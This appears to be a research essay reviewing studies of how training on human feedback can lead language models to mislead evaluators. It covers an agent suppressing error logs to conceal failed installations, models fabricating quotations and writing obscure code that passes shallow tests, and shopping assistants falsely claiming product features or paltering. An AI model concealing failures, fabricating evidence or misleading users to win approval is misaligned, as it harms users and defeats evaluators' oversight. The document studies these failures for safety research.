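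Both descriptions of RLHF fit the worked example. On the routine task, training removes 70% of the errors, as we would expect from Ngo's view. On the hard task, it removes a warning. Evaluators reject 72% of the starting model's answers, which is strong evidence that the model can't do the task, but they reject only 14% of the trained model's answers, although 89% of them are still wrong. A developer would still have this warning if they recorded the original rejection rate or checked a sample of the approved answers more strictly. So the disagreement depends largely on how many important tasks resemble the hard one and whether anyone makes those checks, and the exchange settled neither question.

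### When evaluators see only part of what happened

An evaluator may also approve bad work because they never saw the evidence that it was bad. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case mathematically. In its model, the AI agent knows everything that happened, but the evaluator sees only a record of it, such as a log file. The evaluator uses the record to form beliefs about what the agent did, estimates how good the result was, and compares two attempts by these estimates. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so it learns to score each attempt by how good it looked.

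Lang and colleagues call the difference an *overestimation error* when an attempt looks better than it was, and an *underestimation error* when it looks worse. They then define two ways in which a trained agent can go wrong, each by comparison with a reference agent, usually one that does what is truly best:

- *Deceptive inflation* means that the agent has a larger average overestimation error than the reference agent and also looks better to the evaluator.
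- *Overjustification* means that the agent has a smaller average underestimation error than the reference agent but achieves a worse true result. It gives up real value to make its work look as good as it is.

The word "deceptive" refers to false beliefs that help the agent to score well. Under these definitions an agent need not intend anything.

In one example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then has the option of installing CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. Installing the drivers earns 1 point. A successful CUDA installation earns 10 more, and a failed one loses 5. The agent can stop after the drivers, install CUDA with normal logging, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages. If it suppresses the messages and the installation fails, the log looks exactly as if the agent had stopped after the drivers. Suppose the evaluator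 deducts 1 further point for a concealed failure. The table gives the average result for each choice in two cases. In the first, CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the evaluator thinks a log with no mention of CUDA has a 50% chance of concealing a failure. In the second, the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, and the evaluator thinks the chance of a concealed failure is 90%.

| Agent's choice | True value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value (50% success, 50% suspicion) | True value (10% success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value (10% success, 90% suspicion) |
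|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Install with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and suppress errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the 50% case, the best choice is to install CUDA with normal logging, but suppressing the errors looks better to the evaluator. A concealed failure is worth 1 − 5 − 1, or −5 points. The evaluator, who sees no mention of CUDA, averages those −5 points with the 1 point of an agent that stopped early, and scores the concealed failure −2. An openly reported failure scores −4, so the agent gains 2 points by concealing it. This is deceptive inflation, and the evaluator overrates the agent's results by 1.5 points on average. Lang and colleagues simulated a case with the same probabilities, and the trained agent did suppress the errors.

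Moderate suspicion doesn't prevent concealment. With these values, the agent still benefits from concealing a failure until the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log means a concealed failure. Beyond that point, suspicion can cause the opposite problem, overjustification. In the 10% case, the agent should stop after installing the drivers, but the suspicious evaluator would take its silence for concealment. So the agent attempts an installation that will probably fail, and loses 3.5 points on average to avoid looking dishonest.

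The general theorem covers settings where the same events always produce the same record. If an agent is optimal according to the learned scores but not in truth, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly optimal agent that falls short of the best learned score. The theorem doesn't predict how often this will happen or how much harm it will do. Lang and colleagues note that the evaluators in their model calculate expected values, which real people don't do, and that in complex settings people form beliefs about a few important features rather than everything that might have happened.

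The result also depends on the evaluator not learning the agent's habits. If the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, apparent and true value would be equal on average. In the CUDA example, an evaluator who knew that the agent always attempts the installation and suppresses errors would read every silent log as a concealed failure, so concealment would no longer improve the agent's rating. Human evaluators probably learn some of these habits during a long project, but someone who judges isolated samples from a changing model has little opportunity to do so.

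Developers can correct part of the problem if they know what the evaluator saw and believed. Lang and colleagues included this information in the training for four simulated cases in which standard RLHF had led the agent to choose badly. The agent then chose well in three of them, but not in the 50% case above. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers cannot learn from feedback, however much they collect, that the evaluator values the two differently. How soon the computer's owner discovers a concealed failure depends on when they need CUDA, which could be the same afternoon.

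### Over-optimizing the reward model

The worked example assumed a perfect reward model. Real ones are only approximately right, so optimization also selects for outputs that they mistakenly score highly. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect at OpenAI. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in sufficient quantity, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human evaluators. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

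At first both scores rose. With further optimization the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score reached a peak and fell. Gao and colleagues described the gold score with two formulas, in which d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting model and p and q are fitted coefficients:

- for best-of-n sampling, gold score = d × (p − q × d);
- for reinforcement learning, gold score = d × (p − q × log d).

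The coefficient p describes the initial gain, and q describes how quickly errors in the proxy reduce it. The gold score peaks at d = p / 2q for best-of-n sampling and at d = exp(p/q − 1) for reinforcement learning. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates per prompt, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the damage. The KL penalty only made the model settle earlier, much as if the developers had stopped training sooner, and did not improve the gold score attainable at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this finding might depend on their settings.

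Noise in the proxy can't explain the fall in the true score. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the output with the highest proxy score will rank first partly by luck, but the true score should still rise along with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline mainly to outputs unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it long after it stops helping. Developers at OpenAI had seen optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

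A person reading such an answer can see that it is too long. The gold model stands in for the evaluator, so the experiment measures only errors that evaluators can see. Hidden errors wouldn't show up, because the gold score would rise along with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues noted that their set-up excluded a second kind of over-optimization, which comes from the gap between people's judgments and what they really want. They also estimated the gain from collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model at intervals. By their formula, k rounds add q × d × log k to the gold score. New comparisons help because evaluators can point out what the old proxy got wrong, which they can't do for errors they miss.

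Training on the hard task moved the model by a KL of only 1.2, the same as picking the best of eight samples, whereas Gao and colleagues tested distances of up to about 10. A small KL budget therefore gives much less protection against errors that evaluators make than against errors in the reward model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov et al., 2024) studied methods that train a model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. With GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard, the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these results. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve remains uncertain. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

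Gao and colleagues had found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues derived one in which the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either log M or the KL budget, whichever is smaller. Here M is the number of comparisons, and the KL budget limits how far the model can move from its starting point. They tested the part about M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The rule fitted well, although for the smallest proxy model log M without the square root fitted about equally well. Returns diminish so quickly that, in the rule's simplest form, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion. The rule also implies that developers should increase the KL budget only as fast as log M grows.

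Aouad and colleagues repeated the test with noisy preferences, in which about a third of the labels differed from the gold model's ranking, and the gain followed much the same curve. This is reassuring about careless evaluators, whose random mistakes tend to cancel out. But evaluators repeatedly misjudge hidden errors in the same direction, so a reward model trained on more comparisons from the same people would learn that bias more accurately.

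## Did training on human feedback make evaluators approve more wrong answers?

Wen and colleagues trained language models with reinforcement learning, put the same questions to each model before and after training, and asked human evaluators to judge the answers without knowing which version had written them. After training, the evaluators approved many more of the wrong answers, although the models got hardly any more questions right. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and argued in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training set-up could explain much of this result. They question whether ordinary RLHF would have produced models like these, but don't dispute the evaluators' verdicts.

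### Two tasks and three rewards

The reading task came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages, which average about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. Wen and colleagues kept two options per question, the correct one and the wrong one that received the most votes. The model had to choose an option and write an argument for it. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems, which the model had to solve in Python.

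For reading, the researchers started with Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on 531 examples of answers with arguments. For programming, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-7B on 2,148 reference solutions. Both are small models, far weaker than current ones. The researchers then applied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, in three runs with different proxy rewards:

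- In the task-specific reading run, the reward model had learned from 8,525 human verdicts on answers and arguments. They came from an earlier experiment on debate, whose evaluators had no time limit.
- In the general reading run, the reward model had learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people put a question to two models and pick the better answer.
- In the programming run, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

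The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for the programming run, so they used the two-test rule instead of human judges. The rule imitates the evaluators in their pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as large integers. The researchers measured how simple a test was by counting how many of the starting model's programs passed it. The rule proved a fair stand-in for a hurried evaluator, since its results later had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between evaluators and 0.49 between actual correctness and evaluators' verdicts.

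Thirty-five people judged the reading answers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork. Ten people judged the programs, mainly students of computer science and electronic engineering with Python experience. The researchers had first hired 45 people for the reading task and 20 for the programming task, but dropped those who did badly in a training phase, for example by agreeing with every argument or submitting verdicts that a chatbot seemed to have written. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. Those on the reading task had the passage in front of them, but most people need about a quarter of an hour to read 3,700 words, so in three minutes they could only search for the relevant part.

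The evaluators judged both versions' outputs on 250 questions per task. On 200 of these, the two versions were either both right or both wrong, in balanced numbers. On the other 50, only one version was right. Because this mix was artificial, the researchers reweighted the verdicts to estimate approval, correctness and evaluator error for ordinary questions.

### What the evaluators approved

Correctness barely changed in any of the three runs, but approval rose in all of them.

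| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Mistaken verdicts, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False-approval rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

After the task-specific reading run, evaluators were mistaken more often than if they had tossed a coin.

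The false-approval rate alone doesn't show whether evaluators approved more errors in total, but we can estimate that number from the first two rows. Approval consists of right and wrong outputs that evaluators approved. Mistaken verdicts consist of wrong outputs that they approved and right ones that they rejected. If we add the two together, we get the share of correct outputs plus twice the share of approved wrong outputs, so

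approved wrong outputs = (approval + mistaken verdicts − correctness) / 2

If correctness did not change, approved wrong outputs rose by (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 in every 100 programs. On the reading task, they rose by about 11 in every 100 answers with the task-specific reward and 8 with the general one. Each percentage point that correctness improved would lower these estimates by half a point. No one removed bad outputs before the evaluators saw them, so filtering can't explain the increase.

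For reading, restricting the false-approval rate to questions that both versions got wrong makes the comparison very clean, because each question has two options, so both versions chose the same wrong answer and only their arguments differ. The comparison is less clean for programming, because one wrong program can be closer to correct than another. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test suite and the starting model's passed none, so an evaluator who preferred the trained program was partly responding to a real improvement. In another, the trained model's program passed 32.6% of the tests, compared with 58.1% for the starting model's, but it still misled the evaluators.

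Only the 200 balanced questions can include cases where both versions were wrong, so each false-approval rate is calculated from roughly 100 outputs. In programming, evaluators approved about 30 wrong programs from the model before training and about 48 after. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if all the verdicts were independent, but they may not be, because ten people gave all of them.

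Wen and colleagues also compared each evaluator's error rate on the two versions, to check whether a few easily misled people had produced the result. The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators in the task-specific reading run, 76% in the general one, and nine out of ten in programming. A paired statistical test gave p-values of 0.003 for each reading run and 0.049 for programming, just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

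The evaluators put at least as much effort into judging the trained models as the starting ones. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both. On programming, they spent an average of 558 seconds on a trained model's program and 540 on a starting model's, and they wrote slightly more tests, with more variety, for the trained one. They also became more confident in some of their mistakes. In reading, more of them accepted a wrong answer with 100% confidence after the model was trained, whereas in programming the increase was mainly in approvals at 75% confidence. The payment scheme discouraged people from saying they were unsure, so the confidence figures are not true probabilities.

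Another experiment replaced the proxy rewards with actual correctness. Reading answers earned a reward only if the chosen option was right, and programs only if they passed every test. Evaluators then judged outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, and the false-approval rate rose much less than it had with the proxies. The reading arguments were mostly unconvincing, since the reward did not depend on them, and evaluators often said they were unsure. In programming, the evaluators' confidence matched their accuracy better than before. The proxy rewards must therefore account for a large part of the effect, since reinforcement learning alone does not make wrong outputs much more convincing.

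### How the wrong outputs changed

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the starting model often did so badly, with evidence that was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer it was defending. One question was about the effect of redirecting money towards open-access journals, which are free to read. Both versions wrongly answered that publishers would have more funds. The starting model gave a general argument about publishers' income, while the trained model offered quotations with estimates in billions of dollars. Wen and colleagues describe these as fabricated, and an evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing.

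The trained model also quoted real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, so even an evaluator who looked up the quotation could be misled. The starting model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which evaluators can notice without opening the passage. Training made such contradictions rarer and left subtler mistakes about cause and effect. Evaluators with three minutes rely heavily on visible signs of confusion. Without them, they have to find the relevant part of a long passage.

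In programming, the starting model's wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while some of the trained model's wrong programs passed all three to five of the evaluator's tests. Training never used these tests, so the model can't have adapted to them directly. But simple tests resemble one another, and a program that handles small, ordinary inputs will pass most of them, including the two used to set the reward.

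The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions, the small named parts into which programmers usually divide their code, and higher *cyclomatic complexity*, a count of the separate paths through a program. In one case, the starting model's program was structured clearly enough that evaluators noticed a missing condition just by reading it. They could not follow the trained model's program for the same problem, so they wrote three tests, and it passed them all.

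The trained model also made fewer familiar mistakes, such as code that tries to read past the end of a list, which evaluators often looked for first. This is an improvement when the program is otherwise correct, but when the program is wrong in some other way, the evaluator loses the clue that would have led them to reject it.

Wen and colleagues then tried to detect the wrong programs automatically with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs when a certain trigger appeared, and found that a probe could identify those programs almost perfectly. An improved version of that probe performed little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model. A detector that works on errors a model was deliberately trained to make may therefore be useless against errors that arise from training on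 a flawed reward.

### What the critics found in the code

Chandna and colleagues originally wanted to build on the experiment. They reran the general reading set-up with the published code but without human evaluators, and, as in the original, the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. However, in each run the trained model learned to give the same letter almost every time, with about 98% of its answers either A or B. Even the published starting model chose B on 88.5% of questions. With two options and an even mix of correct letters, a model that always gives the same letter is right half the time without reading anything.

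They traced the behaviour to missing text. The code cut each passage to fit a limit of 482 tokens, about a tenth of an average passage, although Llama 2 can accept 4,096. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened passages, and it judged that between 86% and 88% of the shortened ones no longer contained enough to settle the question. GPT-4o answered at least 92% of the questions correctly when it had the full passage, so it could do the task well, but the estimate still relies on one model's judgments.

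The reward models had even less information. They received the question, the two options and the model's response, but no part of the passage, so they could not distinguish real quotations from invented ones. Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper never mentions this, but a table in its appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the passage is not among them. The main text describes the procedure as standard.

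Under these conditions the model could rarely find the right answer and the reward model could not recognise it, so writing a more persuasive argument was nearly the only way to score higher. The reading runs fit the prediction that hidden errors become more common when the model cannot reach correct answers. But a developer who noticed the missing text would have restored it, which is why Chandna and colleagues call these features bugs.

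The comparison run trained on actual correctness complicates this account slightly. Correctness on the reading task rose in that run, so if the model received the same shortened passages, it must have learned something from them or from the wording of the questions and options. The proxy runs gave the model little opportunity to learn to answer correctly, but we can't say they gave it none.

For programming, Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut off roughly 30 to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. A model under such a limit might learn to write dense code, which people find hard to read. It might also add complicated branches to cover requirements that the missing text could have contained. The critics tested neither explanation and doubted that these limits caused most of the effect.

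The comparison run, in which the researchers trained the model on the full test suites, gives another reason for doubt. If the same limits applied there, they should also have encouraged dense, complicated programs. Yet evaluators were much less likely to be misled than with the two-test reward. The limits may have made the problem worse, but they seem unlikely to have caused it alone.

### What happened when the critics fixed the set-up

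Chandna and colleagues then reran the general reading experiment with three changes. They replaced Llama 2 with Llama-3.1-8B, which can accept 128,000 tokens. They gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. They also rewrote the instructions so that the model reasoned before answering and the reward model's instructions were closer to those in the earlier debate experiment.

With all three changes, the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The proxy reward also rose, so the model was now getting more reward by being right more often. The training curve with these changes starts lower, at 36%, which is worse than guessing, probably because some early responses ran out of space before they reached an answer.

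The critics took the text away again but kept the new model and instructions, to separate the effect of the missing text from that of the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward hacking did not return.

| Model and instructions | Text available | Accuracy | Did the proxy reward rise while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original instructions | Short opening for the model, none for the reward model | About 52% to about 50% | Yes |
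| Llama 2, original instructions | Full passage | Not tested | Not tested |
| Llama 3.1, new instructions | Short opening for the model, none for the reward model | Little better than chance | No |
| Llama 3.1, new instructions | Full passage | 49% to 72% | No |

At one point Chandna and colleagues attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing text. Their own results don't support a claim that strong, because in the third row the text was missing and the hacking did not occur. The missing text clearly stopped the model from learning the task. Testing whether it also caused the hacking would require giving the full passages to the original model, which can't accept an average QuALITY passage. Elsewhere they conclude more cautiously that the effect is fragile, because either a newer model or slightly more realistic instructions was enough to remove it.

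The new instructions might explain why hacking was absent in the third row. They describe a checker that compares every quotation with the passage and marks it as verified or unverified, and they tell the reward model not to trust unverified quotations. Invented quotations were among the trained model's most effective tactics in the original study. If the checker worked as described, a reward model could penalize them without seeing the passage. Neither the original reward models nor the human evaluators had this aid.

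The critics' test can also miss an increase in the number of wrong answers that evaluators approve. Chandna and colleagues count a run as reward hacking if the proxy reward rises while accuracy falls, but a model can become more misleading without becoming less accurate. If its accuracy stays at 50% while its arguments for wrong answers improve, evaluators will approve more wrong answers and the test will not detect it. The original human study reported almost exactly this pattern, with approval rising and correctness hardly changing. Checking whether the same thing happened in the third row would require human evaluators, and the critics did not recruit any.

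They didn't measure false approvals in the successful run either. That model still got 28% of questions wrong, and evaluators may have found its errors more convincing than the starting model's. Even if they did, the total number of approved errors probably fell. Wrong answers dropped from 51 in every 100 to 28, so the false-approval rate would have had to grow by a factor of 1.8 to keep the number of approved errors the same. If it had started at 46.7%, as in the original study, it would have had to reach 85%.

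The critics reran only one of the three set-ups. They left out the task-specific reading run because they had little computing time, and they expected it to have the same faults because its reward model was also never given the passages. Each of their runs took eight specialised processors about three days. For programming, they ran a few checks but did not train a corrected model.

### The original authors' reply

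Wen and colleagues replied in a section of the forum version of the critics' post (2025). They wrote that they had deliberately used flawed reward models to simulate flawed supervision. They described the trained models as *model organisms*, systems that researchers create to exhibit a problem they want to study. By "unintended" they meant that they had not instructed the models to deceive people, shown them examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. They argued that many researchers train on exploitable reward functions without intending models to exploit them.

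The researchers had withheld the passage from the reward model to represent evaluators who have no time to check a long article. On the shortened inputs, they noted that popular training software often truncates text. They wrote that leading laboratories might have enough computing power to train on long inputs, but many other companies might not.

The argument about intention is reasonable, since nobody rewarded the reading model for deceiving people and the human evaluators were separate from the reward model. But the original paper contrasts its method with earlier work that relied on non-standard engineering, and presents its results as typical of a standard RLHF pipeline. A reader would not expect a standard pipeline to hide most of the passage from the model and all of it from the reward model.

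A reward model without the passage also doesn't represent a hurried person very well. The evaluators in the study could search the passage for three minutes, so they had some chance of exposing an invented quotation. Chandna and colleagues add that judges who could not read the whole story in the debate experiment that served as a precedent had other help, such as an opposing argument or a tool that verified quotations. The point about truncation is stronger as a warning, because a small company that accepts default settings could easily make the same mistake, and rising approval would give it no reason to look for one.

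### What the evidence still supports

The human verdicts still show that reinforcement learning on a flawed proxy can make a model's wrong outputs more convincing to people who took no part in the training. The model could instead have learned to exploit quirks of the reward model that any reader would have noticed, such as a preference for length. In the reading runs, the evaluators shared enough of the reward model's weaknesses that arguments trained to score well with it also persuaded them.

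We can't infer from the reading runs how often this happens when developers give their models and reward models adequate information. In the one corrected run, the model learned to answer correctly instead, as the theory predicts for tasks a model can do. Chandna and colleagues consider the underlying risk plausible, especially for future models, and accept that it has already occurred in products trained on users' ratings, but they think the reported effects are probably much too large to apply to ordinary RLHF.

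The programming result has held up better. Most of the problem descriptions were complete, evaluators could run the code, and the comparison run makes the length limits an unlikely explanation. The reward also resembles common practice, since developers now train models to write code that passes automatic tests, though they normally use more than two. But the result depends on ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049. Other researchers could test it again without repeating the training, because Wen (2024) published the trained model as *MisleadLM-code*. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the human study for either task.

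Later experiments support part of the mechanism. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained models with a reward that depended only on how far they shifted a receiver's belief. In one set of tests against stubborn receivers, the models went from about one fabricated claim per game to more than six after 100 training steps. They also fabricated more when tested in other domains. This is good evidence that models will fabricate more when fabrication is rewarded and nothing penalizes it. The setup resembles the original reading runs, in which the reward model could not check a claim against the passage, but it doesn't show what happens when the reward also favours correct answers. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) studied training closer to ordinary RLHF and found that it increased both evaluators' satisfaction and the amount of misleading language.

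None of this is evidence about how long errors take to surface. Wen and colleagues recorded evaluators' verdicts within three or ten minutes, and nobody used the answers or programs afterward. Chandna and colleagues measured accuracy against an answer key. A program that passes every simple test but fails on large numbers might work for one customer for years and fail on another's first day. To learn which is more typical, researchers could run the wrong programs from before and after training on a realistic stream of inputs and record how long each takes to produce its first wrong result.

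## What happens when feedback is given before the consequences are known?

Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy can rate the advice immediately but won't know whether it was good until the television arrives. The immediate rating therefore depends on the customer's prediction of how the purchase will turn out, which is based largely on the conversation itself. An assistant can raise the rating by giving advice that works out well, or by making the customer too optimistic about advice that won't.

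*Hindsight feedback* is a judgment that someone gives after seeing the consequences, real or simulated. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, compared training on immediate ratings with training on hindsight feedback. They describe the difference with two averages:

- foresight value = the average of U(s, z) over what the customer believes about the world;
- hindsight value = the average of U(s, z) over what a separate model of the world predicts.

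Here s is the true state of the world, such as which features a television has, and z is the customer's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what they buy. U is the resulting benefit. The assistant's words affect the purchase in both cases, but they also shape the customer's beliefs about the television, so they can inflate the foresight value without improving anything. This customer may have read every word of the conversation, whereas the evaluators Lang and colleagues analysed see only part of what the agent did.

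### An assistant that knows more than the customer

Liang and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated shop. In each scenario, a customer chooses between three products and has one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution. The assistant can see a list of eight features for each product, although the list sometimes leaves a feature unspecified. The customer sees at most the prices. The *true utility* of the visit is

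- 0 if the customer buys nothing;
- −1 if the customer buys a product that lacks the required feature;
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

One scenario offered televisions at $1,860, $1,438 and $1,010. The first two had 8K resolution, and the list gave no resolution for the third. If the third lacks 8K, buying the $1,438 set has a utility of 1, the $1,860 set 0.77, and the $1,010 set −1. An assistant trained on immediate feedback told the customer that the $1,010 set had 8K resolution, and the customer bought it. A customer who believes this expects a utility of 1 from that set and would expect only 0.70 (1,010 / 1,438) from the $1,438 set. The false answer therefore looks better than the honest one until someone checks the cheaper set's resolution. An assistant trained on hindsight feedback recommended the $1,438 set.

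The training had three steps:

1. A simulated customer consulted the assistants of two shops about the same products and decided what to buy.
2. For immediate feedback, the customer then chose the shop with the better service. For hindsight feedback, the customer first learned the simulated outcome, which was whether the purchase met the requirement.
3. The researchers trained an assistant on 10,000 of these comparisons.

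Meta's Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and the outcomes. The assistants were smaller models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model after training with either PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Wen and colleagues used, or direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no reward model. Satisfaction scores range from −1 to 1.

| Training method | Feedback | Satisfaction | True utility |
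|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Hindsight, outcomes simulated by the 70B model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose to 0.97, or 4.94 on the original five-point scale, while mean true utility fell to −0.71. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of customers must have bought a product without the feature they needed, which left them worse off than if they had bought nothing. Hindsight feedback lowered satisfaction to about 3.8 out of 5 and raised utility to 0.18, still far from the maximum of 1. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated restaurant recommendations and course advice.

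PPO did more damage than DPO when the feedback was immediate. We would expect this if a model learns more ways to please the customer under stronger optimization, although the two methods also differ in other respects.

*Machine Bullshit*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, examined what the assistants said about the cheapest product. It tested the 8-billion-parameter assistant in equal numbers of scenarios where the list showed that the product had the required feature, showed that it did not, or left the feature unspecified.

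| What the list showed | Assistant claimed the feature, before training | After training on immediate feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the list supported about 73% of the assistant's claims that the cheapest product had the feature, but only 39% after. The researchers also estimated the assistant's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. These beliefs changed much less than its claims, so the drop came mostly from the assistant no longer reporting what the list contained, rather than from confusion about the products.

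Before training, unsupported claims and *paltering*, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true, reduced customers' utility by similar amounts. After training, paltering was clearly more harmful, and the estimated loss of utility from it had risen from 0.49 to 0.89. Paltering is harder for customers to catch than an unsupported claim, because checking each sentence won't reveal that the important fact was left out.

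### What people thought before and after the outcome

Simulated customers may not react as people do, so Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online. Each person consulted one of two DPO-trained assistants, choosing questions from a menu and reading replies the researchers had generated in advance. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the assistant from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everybody rated the assistant again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, a choice the researchers used to measure regret.

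| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have seen no meaningful difference between the assistants. First ratings clearly correlated with true utility for the other assistant, but had no significant correlation with it for the one trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47), so the company couldn't have used them to find that assistant's bad conversations.

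The study covered only ten scenarios, and people assigned to the same scenario and assistant read replies from the same prepared set, so the results from the 200 participants are not fully independent. But the assistant trained on hindsight feedback consistently did better across scenarios, so one or two odd conversations are unlikely to explain the result. The participants were also shopping for imaginary products with requirements the researchers gave them. People spending their own money might ask more questions.

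In a separate check, 30 people judged each of ten pairs of conversations, and for every pair the majority preferred the same shop as the simulated customer. This supports using simulated customers in training, although with only ten pairs, the true agreement rate could be as low as about 74%.

There is much less evidence from ordinary use. For *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation, then prompts them again after a related event, such as the arrival of a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel plans. Over two weeks, eight participants contributed 182 conversations and rated 71 of them a second time. Trust changed between the two ratings (p = 0.045), and most changes were downward. Participants attributed their revisions to what they found when they checked the advice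 or returned to their options, rather than to the passage of time alone.

This result is in the same direction as the shop experiment's but could easily be chance. The extension covered six qualities, and testing six unrelated ones would give about a one in four chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 even if nothing had changed. A related email also doesn't prove that the person had followed the chatbot's advice.

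### Why an inaccurate simulation can still help

Developers can rarely wait for real consequences, and it would be wrong to let people suffer bad ones just to collect feedback. Simulating them avoids both problems, but the simulated outcomes will sometimes be wrong. Liang and colleagues argue that these errors matter less than they seem to if they don't depend on what the assistant told the customer.

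Suppose a good purchase is worth 1, a bad one −1, and the simulator reports the wrong outcome 20% of the time regardless of what the assistant said. A good purchase then scores 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and a bad one −0.6. The gap shrinks from 2 to 1.2, but good advice still scores higher, and describing a bad television more persuasively doesn't change its average score. This fits the table's result for the assistant's own 7-billion-parameter model, which simulated outcomes less accurately than the 70B model but still brought utility to 0.12.

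The argument fails if the simulator's mistakes favour particular bad advice. A simulator that treats the assistant's claims as fact will predict that the $1,010 television has 8K resolution. Leaving the conversation out of its instructions prevents this, but the two models can still make the same error independently. If neither accounts for conda omitting a certain marker file, a simulated week of using the changed Pytest will go smoothly. In the shop, the simulator only had to establish whether a product had one feature. The consequences of medical advice or a change to a large program are much harder to predict, and Liang and colleagues accept that complex, multi-stage processes may need more adaptive simulation.

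Hindsight feedback can also leave out the alternatives. Liang and colleagues report a failure in which a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Machines at $950 and $770 both had them, but an assistant trained on hindsight feedback mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it and had no reason to complain, because it met the requirement and the feedback covered only that machine. The utility was 770 / 950, or 0.81. A person would have to compare all three products to discover the error. The researchers' more complete version, oracle hindsight, reveals all the hidden information, but real customers seldom get that.

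Some feedback about consequences already exists in conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses the user's next message, which may report an error or complain that the answer ignored an instruction. The method gives the model this message and recalculates the likelihood of each word in the original answer. A word that becomes less likely probably contributed to the problem, so training can discourage it. This feedback comes from real use and takes no extra work to collect, but it can only cover problems that the user notices before replying.

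### How far ahead the feedback has to look

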